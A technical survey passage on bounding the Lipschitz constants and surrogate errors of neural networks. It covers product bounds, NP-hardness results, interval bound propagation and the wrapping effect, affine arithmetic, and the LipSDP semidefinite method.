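|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
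| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

All four networks learned from the same data, so there was little reason for the true constant to grow with depth. Between 4 and 10 layers, the true constant rose by a factor of 2.6, while the product bound rose by a factor of almost 600. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product bound was about 36 million. Scaman and Virmaux thought this was probably well above the true constant but left the question open because a grid search is impossible with so many inputs. Kuang and colleagues found reports of product bounds that were too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

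### Random networks

Mathematicians can prove much more about networks with random weights, the usual starting point for training. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each and a single output. The weights into the hidden layers have mean 0 and variance 2/N, so without biases each hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. The output weights have variance 1.

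Although a layer preserves length on average, its matrix stretches some directions more. Standard results on random matrices put the norm of a large N-by-N matrix of this kind near 2√2, or 2.83. The output layer's norm is near √N, and the first layer's is near √2 when N is much larger than d. The product bound is then about

√2 · (2√2)ᴸ⁻¹ · √N.

For 12 hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, that is about 13 million.

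For networks with one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues prove that the true constant very likely lies between √d/(4√2) and a fixed multiple of √d. For deeper networks, they prove a lower bound of √d/4 and an upper bound proportional to (3√2)ᴸ · √(d · ln(eN/(d + 1))). This upper bound grows even faster with depth than the product bound, so they left open whether the true constant grows exponentially.

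Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that the true constant for very wide networks without biases is within fixed factors of √(d · ln(eL)). This expression less than doubles from one hidden layer to 12, while the product bound rises by a factor of more than 90,000. For networks with biases from common distributions, such as the normal distribution, their upper bound on the constant grows only with the square root of depth. Almost all of the product bound's growth with depth in these networks is therefore overestimation.

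The theorem for networks without biases requires the layer width N to be at least some multiple of d · L⁶ · ln(eL). For 100 inputs and 12 hidden layers, this expression is about a billion, far more neurons per layer than any practical network has. Training also changes the weights, and Dirksen and colleagues leave trained networks to future work.

These theorems describe changes to the input, which can point in only d independent directions. A replacement layer's error can point in N independent directions, so the part of the network after that layer has N inputs. The theorems for deep networks don't cover that case, but the theorem for one hidden layer does. If the part after the replaced layer has one hidden layer and may receive any vector, its constant is very likely to be at least √N/(4√2). The product bound for that part is about 2√2 · √N, which is at most 16 times too large. For errors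 near the output, the product bound may therefore overestimate the effect by much less than it does for the whole network.

### Dead neurons and biases

Activation functions and biases can also make the product bound too large, even in networks so small that direction plays no part. Kuang and colleagues give an example with two neurons:

y = ReLU(1000x),
z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound can be far too large when one ReLU neuron feeds another. Suppose the first computes y = max(0, 1000x) and the second computes z = max(0, −1000y). Each has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, so the product bound is 10⁶. But y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant of the composition is 0. The second neuron is called dead because no input x can activate it.

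A dead neuron may be much harder to recognise in a deep network. Kuang and colleagues describe a unit that receives a value y from an earlier layer and outputs

α · ReLU(b − a − ReLU(y − a)),

where a is less than b and α is large, for example a million. The output is constant when y is below a or above b, and it falls with slope α when y is between them. The unit therefore either has no effect on the network's constant or can raise it enormously, depending on whether any input can bring y between a and b. Finding out requires knowing which values the earlier layers can produce.

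Biases determine whether neurons reinforce or cancel one another. In another of their examples, a single input x goes to a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, all with input weight 1, and the output adds them with alternating signs:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + ⋯

With 100 hidden neurons, each of the two weight matrices has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, neighbouring neurons cancel each other and the output is always 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, each pair of neurons produces a slope of −1 for x between −1 and 1. The slopes of the 50 pairs add up to −50 there, so the true Lipschitz constant is 50.

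Both networks have the same weight matrices. A method that ignores biases must give a bound that is correct for both, so it can't certify less than 50 for the network that always outputs 0. Kuang and colleagues note that this limitation also applies to the more sophisticated methods based on semidefinite programming. With sine as the activation function and all output weights equal to 1, the product bound is exact when the biases are all 0, but when neighbouring biases differ by π, the neurons cancel and the true constant is 0.

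A tiny change in the biases can also change the true constant abruptly. If all the biases in the ReLU example are equal and we increase every other one by 0.001, the constant jumps from 0 to 50. The slope is that steep only over an interval of length 0.001, so no output changes by more than 0.05. A surrogate with rounded biases could therefore have a much larger Lipschitz constant than the original and still give nearly the same outputs.

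### Rescaling a network without changing it

For any positive number λ, ReLU(λx) equals λ · ReLU(x). So if we divide a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and multiply its outgoing weights by λ, the network computes the same function, but the norms of its weight matrices change.

For example, suppose two layers both use the first section's matrix W, with rows (2.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1), and have ReLU between them. The product bound is 9, and it is exact because both layers stretch (1, 1) the most. Rescaling the first hidden neuron with λ = 1,000 changes the two norms from 3 and 3 to about 2.28 and 2,285. This raises the product bound to about 5,220, although the network's outputs are unchanged. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound.

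Rescaling can also lower the bound. The matrices A and B above are a rescaled pair of identity matrices, so undoing the rescaling reduces their product bound from 100 to 1. Kuang and colleagues lower the bound of a network trained to recognize handwritten digits by searching numerically for good rescalings.

Rescaling also changes local errors. In the example with λ = 1,000, an error in the first hidden neuron becomes 1,000 times smaller, and the next layer amplifies it 1,000 times more. A bound that tracks each neuron's error separately is therefore the same before and after. The product bound uses only the length of the whole layer's error vector, so it must cover the case where all of the error is in the neuron with the largest outgoing weights.

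### Layers with huge or infinite constants

A product bound is useless if even one layer's Lipschitz constant is infinite, as it is for the usual version of self-attention when inputs are unbounded. Self-attention replaces the vector at each position in a text with a weighted average over all positions. In the usual version, the weights depend exponentially on dot products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this version's Lipschitz constant is infinite in every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm and the largest-coordinate norm.

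Suppose, for example, that three positions hold the numbers 0, t and −t, and position i gives position j a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). The position that holds 0 weights all three equally, so its output is 0. A small increase in its value moves weight from −t to t, and its output rises at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3. For t = 10 the rate is 67, and for t = 100 it is 6,667. In general, the rate grows with the variance of the values at the other positions, and that variance has no upper limit.

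The constant is finite on bounded domains. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) bounds it there using the domain's diameter and suggests controlling the diameter to control the constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) collects explicit bounds for inputs within a ball, including a tighter one for balls centred at zero. Kim and colleagues obtain a finite constant for all inputs by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance. This can be done in a new model, but it doesn't help to bound the errors of an existing one.

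Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, is steep where its input has almost no variance. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides the result by √(v + ε), where v is the variance of the coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without learned scales and biases, its Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵. When the variance is near 1, the layer stretches differences by at most a factor of about 1.

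A transformer with 12 blocks typically has 24 normalization layers within its blocks. A chain of 24 such layers with nothing between them would have a product bound of 10⁶⁰, and this bound is exact. A vector with equal coordinates becomes zero at the first layer and stays zero, and each layer is steepest at the input it receives in this case. However, a normalized vector with n coordinates has length at most √n, so two outputs can differ by at most 2√n. The constant of 10⁶⁰ therefore applies only to tiny differences between inputs whose coordinates are nearly equal. A useful bound for a transformer also needs a lower limit on the variance of the input to each normalization layer.

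Using too large a constant for even a simple activation function can inflate the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid function a constant of 1 instead of the 1/4 that Luo and colleagues derive. With 12 sigmoid layers, this makes the bound 4¹² (about 17 million) times larger than it would be with 1/4.

### Why the true constant is hard to compute

One way to avoid these problems would be to compute the true Lipschitz constant. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron is either on or off for a given input, so the network acts locally as the matrix M₂DM₁. Here M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices, and D is diagonal, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of M₂DM₁ over all on–off patterns that occur on a region of inputs. With n hidden neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns.

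Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding this maximum is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Their proof encodes a known hard problem, maximising a quadratic function over the corners of a cube, in the weights of a network where every on–off pattern occurs.

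The problem remains hard for very simple networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider networks of the form

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + ⋯ + ReLU(aₙ·x),

with no biases and every output weight equal to 1. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of such a network is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding some of the vectors a₁, …, aₙ. They prove that deciding whether this length reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

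Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) show that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of s¹⁻ᶜ, where s is the size of the network's description and c is any positive number. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that certain logic problems can't be solved in less than exponential time. The result applies to input changes measured by the largest coordinate or by the sum of absolute values.

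Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, for networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. This is plausible because such an estimate must be 0 whenever the true constant is 0, so the algorithm would have to recognise every network whose neurons are dead or cancel completely.

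The time needed to compute the constant depends heavily on the number of inputs. A ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons divides its input space into regions on which it is linear. Checking every region takes time roughly proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d), which may be manageable for two or three inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible under the exponential time hypothesis. For networks of the simple form above, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana note that faster methods exist for few inputs if a fixed relative accuracy is enough. But bounding a surrogate's error requires the constant of the layers that follow each replaced layer, and those layers often receive hundreds or thousands of inputs.

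These results rule out an algorithm that is both fast and accurate for every network. They don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases, and they allow methods that are sometimes slow or sometimes loose. One such method, from Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact constant by mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record whether each neuron is on or off. The method takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a correct upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis consider it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers, but on small networks it can be used to check how close the results of faster methods are to the exact constant.

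## Interval propagation and the wrapping effect

Interval bound propagation uses a network's weights and biases to compute a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, starting from limits on the inputs and working through one layer at a time. Each layer's limits describe a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, point out that the calculation takes only two passes through the network. This makes it feasible for networks far too large for an exact calculation.

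### Passing a box through one layer

Suppose a box has centre c and half-widths r, so that coordinate i lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. A layer's weights W and biases b move the centre to Wc + b and change the half-widths to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. The absolute values appear because an output is furthest from its centre when every input's deviation pushes the weighted sum in the same direction. The new box is the smallest one that contains all the outputs. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval from l to u onto the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

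The first section's matrix W has rows (2.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1). If the inputs lie within 0.1 of (1, −1) in each coordinate, the outputs of W lie in a box with centre (1.2, −1.2) and half-width 0.3 in both coordinates. The first neuron's value before ReLU is therefore between 0.9 and 1.5, and the second's is between −1.5 and −0.9. ReLU sets the second to zero for every input in the range, a fact the product bound does not use.

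Interval propagation also gives the exact output in the previous section's example of a dead neuron. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron, max(0, 1000x), lies between 0 and 1,000. The second neuron multiplies this by −1,000, which gives an interval from −1,000,000 to 0, so its ReLU outputs exactly 0.

The result is a proof only if the computer also rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, describes this arithmetic as a way to automatically track how many digits of a result are correct.

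### Adding a surrogate's local errors

The same rule limits the errors of a surrogate. Let the vector rₗ limit the accumulated error in each neuron of layer l, and let dₗ limit each neuron's local error on the surrogate's activations. The original layer's weights turn errors of up to rₗ₋₁ into errors of up to |Wₗ|rₗ₋₁, and ReLU can't enlarge the error in any neuron. The accumulated errors therefore stay within

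rₗ = |Wₗ| rₗ₋₁ + dₗ,

starting from r₀ = 0. After n layers this gives

rₙ = dₙ + |Wₙ| dₙ₋₁ + |Wₙ| |Wₙ₋₁| dₙ₋₂ + ⋯

This is the earlier closed form with matrices in place of norms. Its largest coordinate never exceeds the product bound computed in the largest-coordinate norm, because the norm of W is then the largest row sum of |W|.

Interval propagation can also give dₗ. If the replacement changes the weights by ΔW and the biases by Δb, and the vector m bounds the absolute values of the surrogate's activations entering the layer, then |ΔW|m + |Δb| bounds the local error. For the rounded version of W and inputs between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.2 for each neuron, and the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) attain it.

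The 12-layer network in the previous section alternated between A = diag(10, 0.1) and B = diag(0.1, 10). If each replacement layer shifts each coordinate by at most 0.01, the recursion limits the final errors to 0.066 in the first coordinate and 0.66 in the second. The second figure equals the bound from the tail constants. Tracking each neuron separately removes all of the product bound's overestimation here because no layer mixes the coordinates.

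### Rotations and the wrapping effect

Boxes give loose bounds when a layer mixes coordinates, as a rotation does. If the square of points with coordinates between −1 and 1 is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest axis-aligned box around it has half-width √2, or about 1.41, because every entry of the rotation matrix has absolute value 1/√2. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a half-width of 2. Each further step multiplies the half-width by √2, so it reaches 16 after eight rotations. By then the original square has turned through a full circle, and its half-width is still 1.

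Each step computes the smallest box around the rotated previous box, so the excess comes entirely from repeatedly enclosing the set. This growth, called the wrapping effect, gets worse when the same turn is split into smaller steps. A rotation by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees multiplies the half-width by cos θ + sin θ, so 360 rotations of one degree each multiply it by about 480. As the steps get smaller, the factor for the full turn approaches about 535.

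The effect on a surrogate's error bound is just as strong. Suppose 24 layers each rotate by 45 degrees, with biases large enough to keep every neuron active, and each replacement adds an error of at most 0.01 per coordinate. The recursion gives an error bound of 99, while the largest possible error is 0.29. The Euclidean product bound is much tighter because a rotation has norm 1. Each local error has length at most 0.0141, so the 24 errors add up to at most 0.34.

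Mathematicians met this problem in verified integration long before they applied intervals to neural networks. Verified integration computes a region certain to contain the true state of a system that changes over time according to a differential equation. It usually takes many short steps and encloses the possible states in a new box after each one. Moore explains that if the true region is a rigidly rotating rectangle, the boxes can become arbitrarily wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect in neural networks and cites a 1993 paper by Arnold Neumaier for the term "wrapping effect".

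Moore measured the wrapping effect on a pair of equations whose solutions are sine and cosine, so the state moves around a circle. Between times 3 and 9, the error bounds from ordinary boxes grew by a factor of 420. With small steps, wrapping alone should multiply a box's width by about 2.72 per unit of time, or 403 over six units, which could explain nearly all of this growth. When Moore let the coordinate axes move with the solution, the bounds grew by a factor of only about 15.

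A growing interval doesn't always mean that the method is overestimating. In another of Moore's examples, each number in a sequence follows from the one before by

Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁.

An error in I₀ grows by a factor of 1 × 2 × ⋯ × 7 = 5,040 between I₀ and I₇. If we know I₀ only to within an interval of width 0.01, interval arithmetic gives an interval of width 50.4 for I₇, and this width is exact. Starting from the rounded value 0.63 gives I₇ = 10.8, while the true value is 0.112. Running the sequence backwards from I₇ to I₀ shrinks the interval by the same factor.

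In *Taylor forms*, a review of verified computation methods, Neumaier (2002) distinguishes wrapping from two other sources of overestimation. Dependence arises when a variable occurs more than once. If x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2. Cancellation arises when quantities nearly cancel in a sum but the widths of their intervals still add. Wrapping comes from long chains of nested operations, and Neumaier relates its size to the depth of the chain after merging consecutive linear operations into one. The size and signs of the coefficients determine how much wrapping actually occurs, and he considers a complete analysis possible only in simple cases.

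### Random orthogonal layers

One of these simple cases is a chain of random orthogonal matrices, which generalise rotations and reflections to any number of dimensions. They preserve Euclidean length, and some engineers use them as initial weights for deep networks. Krukowski and colleagues prove that for large n, a random n-by-n orthogonal matrix multiplies a box's half-widths by about √(2n/π).

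This happens because each row of the matrix is a random vector of length 1, so its entries have a typical size of about 1/√n. The half-width grows by a factor equal to the sum of their absolute values, which is proportional to √n. This factor is about 8 for a width of 100 and about 25 for a width of 1,000.

When interval propagation encloses the set in a new box after every layer, these factors multiply. For ten layers of width 100 and inputs between −1 and 1, the computed half-width is about 10⁹. The product of the ten matrices is itself orthogonal, so the smallest box around the true outputs has a half-width of about 8. The Euclidean product bound gives 10, the distance from the centre of the input box to a corner.

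Surrogate errors behave similarly. If every replacement in this network adds an error of at most 0.01 to each neuron, the recursion gives an error bound of about 1.5 million. The largest possible error is about 0.73, so nearly all the growth in the bound comes from the method.

The theorem covers only linear layers, but activation functions don't remove the dependence on layer width. In the random ReLU networks of the previous section, an interval calculation multiplies the interval half-widths by about 113 when all 10,000 neurons of a layer are active, and by about 56 when half of the incoming neurons are certain to be off. The product bound's factor for the same layer is 2.83.

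### When boxes are exact

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the boxes from layer-by-layer propagation with the smallest possible ones. For a network without activation functions, input half-widths ε lead to output half-widths of

|Wₙ ⋯ W₁| ε for the smallest box, and
|Wₙ| ⋯ |W₁| ε for the layer-by-layer box.

Positive and negative terms can cancel in the first formula, which multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, but not in the second, which takes absolute values first.

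For two layers, the boxes agree for every input box only if the products of the two weights on different paths from the same input to the same output never have opposite signs. Each of these paths goes through a different hidden neuron. Matrices without negative entries satisfy this condition, but so do some others.

The condition greatly restricts what the network can compute. Suppose the combined matrix is d × d and none of the weights or entries is zero. Then the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 signs can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 of the 10,000 signs.

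Mao and colleagues define a network's tightness as the half-width of the smallest box divided by that of the layer-by-layer box. A tightness of 1 means that intervals are exact, and the eight rotations above have a tightness of 1/16. For two linear layers with random, normally distributed weights, the ratio of the average half-widths is about √(π/(2n)), where n is the number of hidden neurons, or 0.056 for 500 neurons. This ratio is the inverse of the factor for orthogonal layers, so overestimation depends on width in the same way in both theorems.

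Tightness falls at least exponentially with depth. For L random linear layers, it is at most the tightness of a two-layer network with a hidden layer as wide as the narrowest one, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). With 12 layers and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the layer-by-layer box is on average more than 30 million times too wide. Rescaling all the weights doesn't help, because it changes this box and the tightest possible box by the same factor. In wide two-layer networks, ReLU makes intervals tighter by a factor of about √2, since it switches off half the neurons. A later revision of the paper adds machine-checkable versions of all the proofs.

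Another of their theorems concerns a matrix that projects a large space onto k random directions and back, stored as two factors. Passing a box through the factors one at a time multiplies its half-widths by about 2k/π on average, while multiplying the factors together first gives about √(2k/π). For k = 50, these are 32 and 5.6. It is therefore better to multiply the factors together before bounding the error of such a low-rank surrogate, even though storing them separately saves memory.

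### Training networks for interval bounds

Finding the smallest output box of a ReLU network is generally intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore measure a local tightness, which compares how fast the smallest box and the box from interval propagation grow around an input when the input box is extremely small. No neuron switches on or off within such a small box, so the network acts as a linear one. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the local tightness agreed with the exact tightness to within 0.5% for input boxes up to the size used in training, and to within 2.2% for boxes twice that size.

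They then trained a four-layer network in several ways to classify small colour images from CIFAR-10. PGD trains on perturbed images that approximately maximise the error and computes no intervals. COLT trains with bounds other than intervals. IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on intervals, SABR propagates small boxes within the permitted range of perturbations, and IBP propagates the whole range. The table gives results for perturbations of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and tightness for 8/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted perturbation changes the class. The COLT and IBP-R accuracies come from earlier papers.

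| Training method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | not given | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 | 0.977 |

For the network trained with PGD at 2/255, layer-by-layer boxes are about a thousand times too wide after four layers. Interval training changes the network in a way that removes most of this excess width, but lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. The network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 has a tightness of only 0.033. This is possible because the verifier uses methods stronger than intervals, and certification with such methods does not require high tightness.

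Mao and colleagues used intervals to train networks with 3 to 13 layers and found that tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. The share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers. They attribute the decline beyond seven layers to the stronger restrictions that training had to place on deeper networks to keep their boxes small. Widening the networks lowered tightness only gradually, and certified accuracy kept improving.

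Morawiecki and colleagues add the squared widths of the boxes in every layer to the training loss. After 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified error rate was more than 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary interval training, but the final results were similar. Smaller boxes are not necessarily tighter, since halving all the weights of a linear network shrinks its boxes but leaves their tightness unchanged.

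These methods are of limited use for surrogates because the original network usually already exists. Retraining it to suit interval propagation gives a bound for a different and probably less accurate network.

Interval arithmetic also has limits that training can't remove. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev, which shows that networks analysed with intervals can't precisely approximate functions with points of non-invertibility. The absolute value |x| has such a point at 0, where it stops falling and starts to rise. The obvious network for computing it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. The bound is likewise twice the true maximum for any interval centred at 0.

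Mao and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev, which shows that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as desired by a ReLU network that intervals can certify. The two results can both hold because a small absolute error may still be large relative to a very small input box. The earlier theorem also proves only that a suitable network exists, and an ordinary trained network need not resemble it.

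### Shapes that keep track of dependence

At first, Moore's moving coordinates made the bounds grow faster. The program had replaced variables with intervals too early, so terms containing the same variable could no longer cancel. Moore had to cancel these terms by hand before the computer used any intervals.

Affine arithmetic does this automatically. It writes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables that each lie between −1 and 1. Krukowski and colleagues give the example of 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic puts their sum between −5 and 9, while affine arithmetic simplifies it to 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3. The set of values that several neurons can take together is a zonotope, a shape whose sides can point in many directions. A weight matrix maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so the eight rotations give the correct half-width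 of 1.

Affine arithmetic is also exact at a ReLU neuron that is always on or always off. If the neuron's input can be positive or negative, its output is no longer a linear function of the shared variables. The method then replaces ReLU with a straight line and adds a new variable for the difference. For an input t between −1 and 1, one possible choice is

ReLU(t) = t/2 + 1/4 + e/4, with e between −1 and 1.

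More generally, for an input between L and U with L < 0 < U, the line of slope U/(U − L) leaves an error term of half-width U|L|/(2(U − L)). This term is small if the neuron is nearly always on or nearly always off, and largest if its input range is centred at zero. The analysis treats the new variable e as independent of all the others, although it depends on t, so later cancellations can be incomplete.

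The line above has the smallest error term, but it allows outputs down to −0.5, even though ReLU's outputs are never negative. Krukowski and colleagues choose a flatter line, with a slope of 1/4 in this case, which raises the lowest allowed output to −0.25 but increases the half-width of the error term from 0.25 to 0.375.

For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the terms x/2 and −x/2 cancel, and affine arithmetic gives the correct range from 0 to 1. The previous section's 100 ReLU neurons, with alternating signs and equal biases, have a combined output that is always 0. If the biases are 0 and x lies between 1 and 2, affine arithmetic gives exactly 0 because every neuron is certain to be active. But if x lies between −1 and 1, the 100 error terms don't cancel, and affine arithmetic gives a range from −25 to 25.

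The next table gives the half-width of the output range under each method, using the line with the smallest error term for affine arithmetic.

| Network and inputs | Product bound | Intervals | Affine arithmetic | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 45-degree rotations, inputs from −1 to 1 | 1.41 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten random orthogonal layers of width 100, inputs from −1 to 1 | 10 | 10⁹ | 8 | 8 |
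| 100 cancelling neurons, x from 1 to 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 cancelling neurons, x from −1 to 1 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Dead neuron, x from −1 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 416,667 | 0 |

Affine arithmetic is worse than intervals in the last row. Its line allows the first neuron to output values down to −500, and multiplying these by −1,000 makes the second neuron appear active for some inputs. A program can avoid this by also computing intervals and using the tighter limit for each neuron.

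Linear bound propagation also tracks dependence. For each neuron, it computes two linear functions of the network's inputs that bound the neuron's value from below and above. Substituting these functions into the next layer's weighted sums lets shared inputs cancel. The method is exact through linear layers and, like affine arithmetic, adds slack at each uncertain neuron.

At a ReLU neuron whose input t lies between L and U, the upper function is the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). The lower function can be any line a·t with a between 0 and 1. For the 100 cancelling neurons with x between −1 and 1, choosing a = 1/2 for every neuron gives an output range from −25 to 25, as affine arithmetic does. Choosing a = 0 or a = 1 for every neuron gives −50 to 50, so the choice of slopes can determine whether the method improves on intervals.

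### Measured comparisons

Mao and colleagues show that interval slack can prevent a proof even in a tiny network. In their example with two inputs and one hidden layer, the second class's score is always at least 0.3 below the first's. Layer-by-layer intervals give an upper bound of 0.6 above the first's score, so they can't prove that the first class always scores higher. The smallest possible boxes would be enough to prove it.

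Krukowski and colleagues compared methods on several image classifiers, including convolutional networks of three sizes. They drew boxes around inputs near the boundary between two classes and computed the range of the output probabilities. They also ran each network on 1,000 random points from the box, which gave a lower limit on the true range. For networks trained in the ordinary way, intervals soon gave the uninformative range of 0 to 1 as the boxes grew. Affine arithmetic gave much narrower ranges. For the medium and large digit classifiers, these were close to the sampled ranges, and therefore to the true ones. The gap between the two methods was smaller for networks trained with intervals, and smaller still when training used larger boxes.

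However, these inputs are a favourable test for affine arithmetic. Near a class boundary, the true ranges of the probabilities are already wide, and no range can be wider than 1, so affine arithmetic has less room to overestimate them. The results may not carry over to surrogate errors, which have no upper limit unless the output layer imposes one.

Krukowski and colleagues also tested doubleton arithmetic, which adds a box in rotated coordinates to a linear description of the set. Its bounds were nearly identical to those of affine arithmetic, but it was orders of magnitude slower on large networks. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the widest hidden layer's width, and it took unacceptably long even for a small network on colour images. The computation required by affine arithmetic depends on the input box, because each uncertain neuron adds another variable.

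The experiments don't include linear bound propagation, so they show that affine arithmetic beats plain intervals but not how it compares with other methods that track dependence. Neumaier raised a similar objection in 2002, when the only numerical comparisons of affine arithmetic were with plain interval evaluation.

In verified integration, richer shapes have helped over much longer chains of steps. Neumaier reports a comparison of two methods on the orbit of an asteroid. One used parallelepipeds, which are skewed boxes, and the other used Taylor models, which describe a set by polynomials plus an error interval. The Taylor method overestimated about 1,000 times less per orbit but took about 60 times as much computing time. Neumaier still rejects the claim that Taylor models practically eliminate wrapping. The polynomial part does not wrap, but the error intervals can, and for most problems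 rounding errors alone eventually make the bounds meaningless unless the program takes special measures.

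## Semidefinite bounds on the Lipschitz constant of several layers together

A Lipschitz constant limits how much activations can change between two inputs, whereas boxes and zonotopes limit the values that activations can take. A bound on the Lipschitz constant also becomes tighter when a method considers several layers together. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known method of this kind. Unlike the product bound, LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of a common activation function stays between two fixed numbers.

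### Slope restriction as a quadratic inequality

Compare one neuron's values on two inputs. Let v be the change before the activation function and u the change after it. The slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so u lies between 0 and v. Fazlyab and colleagues call this property slope restriction. It is equivalent to the inequality

u(v − u) ≥ 0.

If v = 3, for example, the inequality holds exactly when u is between 0 and 3. Rearranging it gives u² + (v − u)² ≤ v². The product bound uses only the weaker fact that u² ≤ v², which also allows u = −3. All of LipSDP's advantage over a rescaled product bound comes from excluding such sign changes.

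For slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes (u − αv)(βv − u) ≥ 0. For GELU, α ≈ −0.13 and β ≈ 1.13, where α is negative because GELU decreases slightly for some negative inputs.

### A certificate for one hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and two inputs that differ by a vector δ. The values entering the activation functions differ by W₁δ, because the biases cancel in the subtraction. Let the vector u contain the changes after the activation functions. The output then changes by W₂u, and the aim is to find the smallest ρ for which

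‖W₂u‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖².

The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ.

Each hidden neuron satisfies its own quadratic inequality. LipSDP multiplies the inequality for neuron i by 2λᵢ, where the multiplier λᵢ is any non-negative number, and adds the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, this gives

2uᵀT(W₁δ − u) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that ρ and the multipliers satisfy

ρ‖δ‖² − ‖W₂u‖² ≥ 2uᵀT(W₁δ − u)

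for all vectors δ and u, including pairs that the network can't produce. For pairs that it can produce, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the left-hand side is too, and the bound follows.

This condition concerns a quadratic expression in the entries of δ and u, so a computer can check it as a property of one matrix. The matrix has four blocks:

| | δ | u |
|---|---|---|
| δ | ρI | −W₁ᵀT |
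| u | −TW₁ | 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ |

The condition holds exactly when this matrix M is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Every block of M is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which solvers can find the global minimum.

Any non-negative multipliers that make the matrix positive semidefinite prove the bound given by ρ, so a fast method can give a guarantee without finding the best multipliers. However, solvers work with rounded numbers, so their answer must be checked to make sure it satisfies the condition.

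### A network with two neurons

The function f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) is a two-layer network whose weight matrices are the column (3, 1), with norm √10, and the row (1, −1), with norm √2. The product of these norms bounds its Lipschitz constant by √20, or about 4.47. The true constant is 2, because the function equals 2x for positive x and 0 for negative x.

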